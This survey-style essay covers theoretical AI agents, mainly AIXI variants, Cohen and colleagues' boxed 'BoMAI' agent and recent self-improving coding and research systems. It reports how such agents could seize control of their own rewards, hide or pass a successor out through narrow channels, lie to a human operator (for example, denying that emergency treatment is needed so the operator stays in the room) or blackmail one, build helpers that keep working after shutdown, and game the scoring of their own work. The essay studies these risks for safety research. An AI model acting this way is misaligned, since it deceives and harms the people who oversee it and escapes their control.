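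A simpler example, from Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. Some rooms are so radioactive that they flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. Suppose a safe room is worth 4 to the robot, and a radioactive room is worth 10 if it does the job properly but nothing if it malfunctions, which happens 80% of the time. The radioactive room is worth 2 on average. A robot that predicts its own actions from its past behavior can learn this and stay out.

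| Choice, when the alternative is worth 4 | AIXI's estimate | Estimate of an agent that predicts its own actions | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the radioactive room | 10 | 2, from experience | 2 |
| Jump into the water | 10 | 2, from its prior | 10 |

AIXI's trust in itself is justified in the water but not in the room. The self-predicting agent avoids both, with good reason only for the room, though its calculation looks the same in each case. Building in trust would get the swimmer off the island, but it would also make the robot ignore its malfunctions again. Wyeth concludes that some trade-off of this kind seems unavoidable.

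### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses one list of hypotheses that cover actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does. The hypotheses may consult a reflective oracle, and the agent looks only one step ahead. The list then includes the agent's policy, so the agent can learn to predict its percepts and actions along the path it actually follows.

This lets it learn about faults without a special repair to the theory. Unlike Wyeth's earlier modification of AIXI, which he now calls "hardened AIXI", it doesn't have to recalculate its past choices. It can learn directly that certain rooms lead to bad actions. It does less well when a crossed wire always swaps left and right. If the agent wants to go left, it still selects left and goes right. Wyeth thinks this is acceptable because the agent at least reports which action it wants.

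If the fault always gives every action at least a small chance of happening, the agent's estimates approach the correct values for all actions. Wyeth admits that this assumption lets the agent explore without choosing to. The swimmer would eventually end up in the water by accident and see itself swim.

Wyeth then tried to show that the agent behaves almost as well as AIXI without such accidents, as long as it trusts itself. According to the theorem, the agent's behaviour will be nearly optimal if it puts enough weight on the true environment together with its own way of choosing. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the proof doesn't account for the possibility that the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth doesn't believe the theorem is true as stated, but he thinks a special "cooperative" kind of oracle might allow a repair.

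The swimmer shows how this can happen. Suppose it is 99% sure of a correct description of itself, in which it stays on the island. To value the jump, it must work out what would happen if it jumped. Its favoured description rules out jumping, so that description drops out of the calculation, and the answer depends only on the remaining 1%. If the swimmer sinks under those hypotheses, it stays, and its behaviour then confirms the favoured description. Raising the 99% to 99.99% changes nothing, because the remaining hypotheses still determine the value of jumping.

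Wyeth also found that once the agent's hypotheses can use reflective oracles, starting with one joint list or two separate ones makes surprisingly little difference. Each way of assigning probabilities stays within a constant factor of the other. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI, which starts out treating itself as separate from the world, can come close to discovering that it is part of the world. Self-reflective AIXI can discover that it is separate.

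### Facing an exact copy

If an agent can be part of the world, the world can also contain a copy of it. *Embedded Agency* asks whether a robot that meets another with the same code and the same experiences should act as if it were choosing for both. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each robot gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

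AIXI would treat the other robot's choice as a fact about the environment that its own choice in the same cycle can't affect. Refusing brings 1 more whatever the other robot does, so AIXI refuses, and two such agents get 1 each. An agent that treats its own action as evidence about the other robot's choice may decide differently. If it has learned that the two choices match 90% of the time, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from refusing, so it cooperates.

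Self-reflective AIXI can reason in this second way, and Wyeth expects this to affect how it plays against copies of itself. He suggests choosing a cooperative oracle specially for such games, but he hadn't studied the question when he wrote. Reflective oracles let the agent form correct beliefs about its copy, but those beliefs alone don't determine which of several consistent ways of playing the two will adopt.

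AIXI counts only the reward that arrives on its own tape, not a copy's reward. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, models an agent that is uncertain which mind in a computed universe it is or will become. The weight this agent gives to another mind's utility falls by about half for each extra bit needed to describe that mind, given a description of its own. An exact copy gets almost the full weight, while a mind that takes 20 more bits to describe gets roughly a millionth of it. Leuenberger presents this as a possible foundation for ethics, but nobody could calculate the weights in practice.

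An agent that knows its own code well enough may have trouble with even simple choices. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows both its own program and the rules of its world. The program searches for a proof of what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that the $5 is better, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

If there were a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", the agent would find it and take the $5. That would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can show this. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

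A related difficulty is that an agent certain it won't take the $5 must divide by zero to calculate what would happen if it did. Self-reflective AIXI never assigns a probability of exactly zero to any finite history, so the calculation is always defined. But if it read its own source code, the probability of some actions could become extremely small, and their estimated values would then depend on whichever unlikely hypotheses still allowed them. Wyeth lists the agent's behavior in this case as an open problem.

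## 2019 to 2022: what a narrow channel limits, in bits and in motive

A channel can restrain an agent in two ways. Its width limits how much information the agent can send and receive, and information theory gives exact results about this limit. Its arrangement, such as who sits at the other end and when the rewards arrive, affects whether the agent has anything to gain from outside events. The computer scientist Michael Cohen and his colleagues, including Hutter, designed an agent that should eventually have no incentive to influence the outside world. In 2022, they argued that an advanced reward-seeker without such restrictions would probably try to take control of its own rewards.

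### How many messages fit through

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, defined a channel's capacity as the highest rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as one likes. He showed that it equals

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Here *X* is the symbol sent and *Y* the symbol received. *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the average number of bits the receiver learns about *X* from *Y*, and the capacity is its largest value as the sender varies how often it uses each symbol. The tapes in AIXI's setup make no errors, so the capacity per cycle is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible symbols, or eight bits for 256 actions. Noise lowers the capacity. A channel that carries one binary digit per step and flips 11% of the digits at random has a capacity of about half a bit per step.

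An agent that can send *b* bits per step for *T* steps has at most 2<sup>*bT*</sup> different messages. Ten steps of eight bits allow about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> messages. In a deterministic world, the same message always has the same result, so the agent can choose among at most 2<sup>*bT*</sup> futures.

This can be a serious restriction. In the earlier factory example, 1,000 machines each needed a new setting every cycle. With 16 possible settings per machine, choosing all the settings takes 4,000 bits. An agent that sends eight bits per cycle can choose settings for only two machines and must leave the rest to chance or to a local controller.

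A channel's capacity doesn't limit how large an effect a message can have. If a dam's operators open the gates when a terminal shows 1 and keep them shut when it shows 0, one bit decides whether the valley floods. The bit only has to select between two outcomes, because the water and machinery that make them so different are already there.

People at the other end can also supply most of the content. An engineer with a list of a million designs can find the agent's favourite by asking 20 yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. The agent sends only 20 bits, but the engineer gets a complete blueprint. A yes-or-no channel can therefore guide the construction of a machine that the agent could not have described through it.

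### The length of a helper's description

The number of bits an agent must send to specify a helper depends on what the outside world already contains. The relevant measure is a conditional form of Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K(h\mid w)$$

This is the length of the shortest program that produces *h*, a full description of the helper, given *w*, everything already on the far side of the channel.

Suppose a helper is a program 8 million bits long that can't be compressed. If the outside world contains only an empty computer, the agent must send all 8 million bits. If the computer already has software libraries that supply 7.9 million of them, the agent must send only the remaining 100,000 or so, plus a few to specify where the libraries fit. If a public catalogue of a billion programs includes the helper, the agent can select it with a 30-bit number.

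Helpers therefore take fewer bits to describe as people build more computers, software and factories, even if the channel stays the same. In 1950, a message asking for a web server would also have had to explain how to build the computer.

However, the agent has to know what is outside. The 30-bit number is useless to an agent that doesn't know how the catalogue works, and that knowledge can come only from its starting assumptions and its percepts, which also carry a limited number of bits. Suppose the machine on the far side is one of 1,024 equally likely types, and each needs different instructions. The agent must receive at least ten bits to be sure which instructions to send.

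A helper with a short description may also be too slow to be useful, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. AIXItl's code, for example, is short enough to pass through almost any channel quickly, but no computer outside would run it fast enough to be useful.

### Twenty-two hours or 2,500 years

A channel of 100 bits per second carries about a dozen typed characters per second. At that rate, sending the 8-million-bit (one-megabyte) program would take about 22 hours. A large AI model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 8 trillion bits, so sending a full copy would take about 2,500 years.

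| What the agent sends | Size in bits | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 1 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogue number of an existing program | 30 | 0.3 seconds | Almost none |
| The missing part of a program | 100,000 | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| A complete program | 8 million | 22 hours | 8 seconds |
| A copy of a large model | 8 trillion | 2,500 years | 93 days |

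The same limit can thus block a full copy but let a short program through. Operators can keep the full copy from getting out within a year by holding the rate below about 250,000 bits per second, which is ample for written conversation. To stop the program for a year, they would have to hold the rate below one bit every four seconds.

The short program may matter more than the copy, because a program that trains a model can be far shorter than the trained model. Most of the information in the model comes from its training data. If the outside world has the data and enough processors, an agent could describe a successor without sending its parameters. The successor might be less capable than the original or have different goals, and someone would still have to provide a data centre, but the channel's capacity doesn't measure these obstacles.

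The figure of 2,500 years also assumes that nothing outside resembles the model. If a public model shared all but a known thousandth of the parameters, the remaining 8 billion bits would take about two and a half years to send. A limit that looks extremely safe when the operators set it can weaken as similar models appear elsewhere.

### Why the results have to come back

An agent that can describe a helper may still have no reason to build one. AIXI counts only the rewards that arrive on its own tape by its last cycle, so it gains from a helper only if the helper's results come back through the channel in time.

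The helper in the earlier example took three steps to build and then earned 0.6 per step, while direct work earned 0.2. Suppose each reward from the helper now takes *d* steps to reach the agent, which earns nothing while it waits. With a horizon of *m* steps, building the helper is better if

$$0.6\,(m-3-d)>0.2\,m,\quad\text{or}\quad m>4.5+1.5\,d$$

A horizon of five steps is still enough when there is no delay, but with a delay of ten steps the agent needs a horizon of at least 20. No horizon is long enough if the rewards never come back.

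The result of a long computation can fit through a narrow return path. The smaller factor of a 20-digit number has at most ten digits and fits into 34 bits, even if a rented computer needed billions of divisions to find it. If the helper improves the agent's reward directly, a single bit can be enough to give the agent a reward of 1 instead of 0. Narrowing the return path therefore does little to remove the motive, and the designers can't close the path completely because a reward-seeker needs a way to receive its rewards.

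An agent that values states of the world doesn't need a return path to have a motive for changing the world. Suppose such an agent wants an orchard to survive for a century, and its designers will close the channel for good tomorrow. A reward-seeker would gain nothing from the orchard after that, but this agent still has a reason to arrange for a gardener today, because its model predicts that the trees will then live longer.

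Hibbard had proposed utility functions based on a model of the world to stop agents from faking their percepts with a delusion box. This remedy makes an agent harder to control through its channel, because an agent that cares about real trees, for example, will act on their behalf even if it will never receive any more information about them.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

A reward-seeker depends on the return path, which suggests a way to make it ignore the outside world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) designed an agent called BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). It is myopic in that it works in fixed-length episodes and counts only the rewards in the current one.

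BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and gives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator has returned and locked the door.

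*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a longer version by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), includes a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. The authors think a nation or a large company could easily afford it. The text channel inside the room can be quite wide, because the design depends on when information leaves the room rather than on how many bits the agent can print.

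BoMAI's actions can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the rewards it tries to maximize. Suppose it runs for 100 episodes of 100 steps, and honest work earns 0.6 per step. It could instead earn nothing in the first episode while persuading the operator to build a helper that would secure a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that maximized its total reward over all 100 episodes would choose the helper, which yields 9,900 rather than 6,000. BoMAI does the honest work because it counts only the current episode, in which work earns 60 and persuasion earns 0.

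Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to Omohundro's argument that agents tend to seek power whatever their goals. BoMAI may still have an incentive to seek power over what happens inside the room, including over the operator, but it gains nothing from power outside.

### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI doesn't know at first how its actions lead to rewards, and an agent that explored freely could do damage while finding out. In some episodes, therefore, a human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses the actions. The chance of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to 1. In the other episodes, BoMAI plans with the most probable model of its environment instead of averaging over all models as AIXI does.

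The first set of theorems assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting are both among BoMAI's hypotheses. BoMAI then eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and it needs the mentor less and less. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of handing episode *i* to the mentor, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

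Here η sets how readily BoMAI asks for help, and Ent(*w*) measures its initial uncertainty. The denominator contains the starting weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. The sum is finite because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has a limited amount to learn.

The limit can still be very high. With η at 0.1, an initial uncertainty of 20 and starting weights of one in a thousand, the right-hand side is 2 million. That would allow up to 200 million episodes, each with a 10% chance of calling the mentor. A model of the whole world would have a starting weight far smaller than one in a thousand. Cohen and colleagues also say that no computer could run BoMAI.

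They suspect that BoMAI would do much better than its mentor, because nobody learns everything that their observations could teach them, and BoMAI would come close. An operator who provided enough medical data might receive excellent ideas for treating cancer, even if the mentor was bad at cancer research.

### Why true isolation isn't enough

The sealed room makes influencing the outside world useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI's world-model also has to predict that such influence is useless. This is harder to guarantee because a computer stores rewards in memory, which something could later alter.

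BoMAI could model its reward as the number the operator types or as whatever number the computer's memory finally contains. Both models predict the same rewards unless someone tampers with the memory, so ordinary experience can't rule out the second, and the choice between them depends on BoMAI's prior. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the stored reward.

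Cohen and colleagues chose a prior that penalises memory use during an episode. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine with two work tapes, one of limited length that it can use at any time and one of unlimited length that it can use only between episodes. A model in which the outside world changes during an episode must fit those changes onto the limited tape, while a model that treats the outside world as frozen can compute the changes on the unlimited tape after the episode ends. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen during an episode has no reason to interfere with it.

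A hypothesis ν with a limited tape of ℓ cells and a machine of *S* internal states gets the weight

$$w(\nu)\;\propto\;\frac{\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S}}{S^2\,N_S}$$

where *N*<sub>*S*</sub> is the number of machines with *S* states and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, each extra cell makes a hypothesis ten times less likely. A model that needs 20 extra cells to follow outside events starts with 10<sup>20</sup> times less weight than an otherwise identical one. If the two models make the same predictions, no amount of evidence will cancel this difference.

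### The theorem

The safety result concerns "benign" models. A model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode match something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The number the operator types is an example. The theorem says that

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}\big]=1$$

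For any level of confidence short of certainty, then, some setting of β is strict enough to reach it.

The proof also assumes that any model that isn't benign, but predicts accurately enough what happens when BoMAI follows its own policy, uses more space than a perfectly accurate model. Intuitively, modelling the room and the outside world together should take more memory than modelling the room alone.

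The rest of the proof shows that BoMAI's favourite model eventually becomes accurate about the policy BoMAI follows. A strict enough β also makes it likely that, after some point, the favourite never uses more space than the true model. For example, if the true model starts with 1,000 times the combined weight of all larger models, the chance that larger models keep becoming the favourite again forever is below one in 1,000. By the space assumption, an accurate model that uses no more space than the true model must be benign.

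A stricter β weakens the guaranteed limit on how often BoMAI will need its mentor, because it reduces the true model's weight relative to smaller models. If the true model needs 100 more cells than the smallest models, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces its weight relative to theirs by a factor of about 10<sup>70</sup>.

To test the space assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard. For each, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median, measuring size by the widest layer. The width was 8 for balancing a pendulum, which has a three-number state, and 400 and 1,600 for two walking tasks with 24-number states. These results fit the assumption, but the researchers present them only as preliminary evidence. The evidence is also rather indirect, because these networks choose actions and needn't contain a model of the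 whole task. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but the researchers found no such data.

### Objections to the unambitious agent

In an online discussion, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen offered prizes for criticism of an early draft, and some of the criticism led him to replace the prior. The draft penalised models that ran slowly, but Paul Christiano pointed out that a model could avoid the penalty by doing its calculations in advance and storing the results in a table. By his estimate, the penalty would begin to matter only after an impractically large number of episodes. Cohen accepted the point, and the 2020 version introduced the penalty on memory.

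Another prize-winning objection was that the best predictor of BoMAI's percepts might be a short program that simulates intelligent aliens. The aliens could predict accurately for a long time, then mislead the agent when it served their purposes. Cohen estimated a one in five chance that such models would dominate the draft's prior at some stage. The theorem shows only that the model the agent considers most probable is benign from some episode on, so such a model might do harm before then.

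Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in the early period, BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It can learn that simple fact long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Other critics accepted the theorem but questioned its value. Wei Dai, another prize-winner, suggested that BoMAI might earn high rewards by persuading the operator to adopt a worldview that favoured generosity to the AI. The operator might then spread that worldview outside, where it could do lasting harm even though BoMAI had no interest in the effect. Cohen thought a catastrophe was unlikely to happen by accident when nothing was selecting for it, and that if an operator did come out strangely devoted to the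 machine, people could change the setup and try again. Dai replied that repeated small changes would also give them more chances to encounter a truly dangerous form of persuasion.

The rule about the door can also give BoMAI a reason to lie. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes and BoMAI says so, the operator will leave and BoMAI will get no reward for the rest of the episode. With 50 steps left and a reward of 0.6 per step, telling the truth would forfeit 30, so BoMAI would say no.

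More generally, BoMAI is rewarded for answers that look good to the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggested using one episode to ask for a proposal and the next to ask for the best argument against it, so that operators become better judges. Dai pointed out that BoMAI would choose the counterargument for its plausibility too, so the operator would need a reply to that, and so on. With three replies to each argument, ten rounds would produce 59,049 lines of debate. Cohen also suggested putting two competing agents in the room to search for flaws in each other's arguments.

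The authors suggest that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They don't consider this very dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

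Christiano also doubted that BoMAI could compete. He thought an operator who received merely convincing answers would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

The theorem protects against BoMAI's plans for the outside world but doesn't cover what people do with its ideas, including its designs for other AIs. Cohen said he would ask BoMAI how to build a safe AI without its restrictions, then use the next episode to ask why the design would fail. BoMAI would have no motive to get the new AI built, but a person could carry the plan out of the room and build the new AI, much as Tallinn had expected people to do with the plans from Karnofsky's planner. The new AI might have a long horizon and an internet connection.

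### The argument that advanced agents would seize their rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about agents without such restrictions. When people send a reward to show that they approve of something, the agent has to work out what they approve of. It may conclude that its goal is the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove this wrong.

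*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary of the paper for general readers in The Conversation, gives the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which receives it as its reward. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. The agent can find out which one determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper and learn that only the camera's view determines its reward.

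The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose the agent normally earns 0.6 per step, and the test costs it one step's reward. If the camera explanation is correct, it can earn 1 in every later step. With *p* as the probability of that explanation and *n* as the number of steps left, the agent should run the test if

$$0.4\,p\,(n-1)>0.6,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{1.5}{n-1}$$

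With 1,000 steps left, a probability of 0.16% is enough to justify the test. With five steps left, the agent needs to be more than 37.5% sure, and with two steps left, the test is never worth running.

In Ring and Orseau's analysis, the reward-seeker used a delusion box once it was confident enough that the box existed. In the newer argument, the agent has a reason to look for such an opportunity. After the test, the agent will try to make sure the camera sees a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. An agent that expects a billion more rewards of 1 would gain about 1,000 in expected reward by reducing the chance of losing them all by one in a million. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

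The argument also applies to helpers. The agent could have an outside machine built to guard the camera or take over the supply of rewards, and the helper's results would reach the agent through the same channel as its rewards. Such a helper might keep working after someone had switched off the original agent, and it would then be too late to stop the helper by controlling the agent's own channel.

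The conclusion depends on six assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | The agent is too limited to think of the camera explanation |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It imitates people or avoids unfamiliar actions |
| It has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation | It has seen only a simple simulated game, which is easier to describe than the computer that runs the game |
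| It can test the explanation cheaply | Its horizon is so short that the test uses up much of its reward |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | A physical barrier supports a proof that the agent can't interfere with its reward |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win | The agent isn't far enough ahead of people |

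BoMAI's short episodes undermine the fourth assumption and its sealed room undermines the fifth, so the two lines of work are consistent even though one describes a harmless reward-seeker and the other a deadly one. Cohen and colleagues also discuss imitation, quantilizers, risk aversion and learning people's goals from their behaviour as possible ways to avoid the deadly outcome, but have concerns about each.

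The step from a tampered camera to a catastrophe depends mostly on the last two assumptions. An agent that can cover a camera with paper may be unable to defeat everyone who might remove the paper. It might also decide that acting quietly is safer than fighting, at least until it is confident of winning.

### Whether trained agents want reward at all

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a different criticism. It argues that training with rewards needn't produce a "reward optimizer", which it defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. In the essay's example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. But training strengthens whatever tendencies led to the reward, the essay argues, so an agent rewarded for eating pizza may simply come to want pizza.

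A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without learning a model of the environment to plan with. AIXI plans with such a model, and its formula explicitly adds up rewards, so the essay's criticism doesn't affect the argument about AIXI. It does challenge extending that argument to AI systems trained with the methods the essay covers.

Cohen replied with the example of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, with only 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use the rewards to work out what counts as success and then pursue that, which he considers the same as deliberately pursuing reward. One of his critics answered that an agent could chase high scores because it liked games or was competitive, without wanting reward for its own sake. The critic agreed that such an agent would probably try to control the process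 that shapes its goals, but to protect those goals rather than collect reward.

The same critic imagined a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he cares about. The monk resembles Everitt's realistic agents, which reject a new goal if the change would be a loss as measured by their present goal. AIXI's only goal is reward, so it has no such reason to refuse.

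## 2025 and 2026: what changes and what stays fixed in working self-improving systems

By 2025, researchers had built systems that rewrote parts of themselves and kept the changes that helped. These systems use language models on ordinary computers, and none computes anything like AIXI's formula. One can still ask whether their decision rule changes and whether a channel limits them, but "the agent" must be defined more exactly, because such a system has three layers that can change separately.

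The trained model is a neural network whose weights, usually billions of numbers, determine what text or code it produces. The software around the model, or harness, controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. The outer loop scores proposed changes and selects which to keep. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes a similar division for robots. After a success, a robot might save its movements as a reusable skill, which changes the harness, or train on them, which changes the weights. It might also change how it produces and judges such updates, which can include changing the outer loop.

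### Models that edit their own weights

Engineers normally train a neural network by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each weight. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) instead had a language model with 27 billion weights write the adjustments itself. Their system, SELFWRITE, dates from November 2026.

In each round, the model answers 500 maths problems four times each and studies the results. It can inspect its weights and compare its internal activity on problems it solved and problems it failed. It then writes a program that makes a small change to the weights, for example by removing a pattern of activity typical of wrong answers. Eight separate sessions each produce one change. The outer loop scores all eight on a fixed set of 500 problems that the sessions can't access. If the best change beats the current model, the loop merges it into the weights, and the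 edited model writes the next round's changes.

Over five rounds, the loop accepted four changes, and the score on the fixed set rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. Part of that rise may be luck, because the loop kept choosing the best of eight changes on the same problems. If eight changes had no effect and each had an even chance of looking slightly better than the current model, at least one would look better 255 times out of 256. One accepted change gained only 0.10 percentage points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. A separate set of 500 problems not used for selection gives better evidence. The score on that set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

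Zhang and Li report no comparison with random weight changes selected in the same way, which would show how much the model's study of itself contributed. They also report no run in which the original model wrote every change, so it isn't clear that editing made the model a better editor. The largest gain, 1.20 points, came from the first change, which the unedited model wrote. The fifth round found no improvement.

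*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works with its current weights by "day" and considers changing them at "night". It can run practice tasks with the old and the edited weights side by side, and a night may end without a change. No stronger model advises it, and the only outside signal it gets is whether it completed each task.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model a part in the outer loop. In its system, MASS, copies of one model carry out research tasks, judge which results are better and revise the written plan that divides the work among them. The researchers then train the model on its best work by ordinary gradient descent, and the trained model takes over all three roles. After two rounds, it won 69.9% of comparisons with the original on three test tasks, as judged by a stronger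 outside model. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%, though it had trained only on examples of doing the tasks.

The judge in MASS decides which plans and examples to keep, so part of the outer loop changes along with the weights. Lee and colleagues warn that a model's feedback on its own work can reinforce its errors, because the same learned assumptions produce both the work and the feedback. Their final comparison with an outside judge is therefore more convincing than the model's judgments of its own work.

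### Rewriting the code around a fixed model

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the weights fixed and let a coding agent rewrite its own harness. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove a rewrite was worthwhile, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes the rewrite and then tests it.

The system starts with one agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. At each step, the outer loop picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The loop tests the resulting agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. An agent that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

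Over 80 steps, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes were simple, such as a tool that edited part of a file instead of replacing all of it. Others changed how the agent worked, such as by having it attempt a task several times and asking a model to pick the best attempt.

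Two comparison runs tested the design. When the original agent wrote every change, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. When the loop kept only the latest working agent, a single bad change made later progress harder. The archive protected the main run from this problem. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, at steps 4 and 56, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

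The same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote all the changes. Replacing the original harness with the improved one also raised other models' scores, from 19.0% to 59.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent could rewrite its whole program, but it couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

In September 2026, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues applied a similar method to an agent that does AI research tasks (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). Their system, AIDE², tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven. The agent's score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. One important change replaced the full record of earlier attempts with a short summary. This made the typical prompt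 7 to 50 times shorter, so the agent could make more attempts for the same money.

The rewrites also reduced cheating. On 38 test cases of a kind not used in selection, the original agent improved its measured result without a matching real gain 55% of the time, and the final agent did so 32% of the time. Nobody had selected for this reduction, and Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites caused it. One rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script that had failed every test case in a task whenever a single one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it meant a change to the agent's code had affected how the outer loop scored the agent.

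### Changing the part that proposes changes

Getting better at a task doesn't always make an agent better at improving itself. Practice at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't help an agent edit its own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the two skills were linked because both the task and the self-improvement were coding. The DGM also used a fixed routine, designed by people, to turn test results into instructions for the next change.

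*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that routine editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that proposes changes, and the second part can rewrite both. On test tasks that involved predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, its score rose from 0 to 0.710, though the starting score is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. In a second task, designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the part that proposed changes stayed fixed, the final scores were only 0 and 0.213. A version of the DGM that people had customised for each task reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant.

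A transfer test gives the best evidence that the program had become better at improving programs. The researchers took the proposing part from those runs, froze it, and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The score rose from 0 to 0.620. The original proposing part made no improvement in 50 attempts, and transferring only the part that did the tasks raised the score by 0.100. The transferred programs had acquired a log for comparing recent results with older ones and a memory for plans and past mistakes.

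This advantage became much smaller when the proposing part could keep changing. After 200 steps, programs that began with the transferred parts scored 0.640 and those that began from scratch scored 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. A head start in self-improvement may therefore save time without leading to a much better result. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that hyperagents improve at an accelerating rate. The language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

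Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² more directly. In the main run, the engineers' agent had done all the rewriting, so the rewritten agents had never worked on themselves. The researchers then let one of these agents take over the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent in three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the individual runs varied too much to show which was the better improver.

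Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, describe a system that can change its training data, harness and weights. It also decides the order of these changes and revises its policy for choosing that order, but it cannot change the final evaluator. Of 45 recent systems they surveyed, 69% improved themselves against a target that a computer could check easily, such as a software test or an answer key. An outer loop can select only for what it can measure, so these results are weak evidence about self-improvement in fields such as law or history, where no such target exists.

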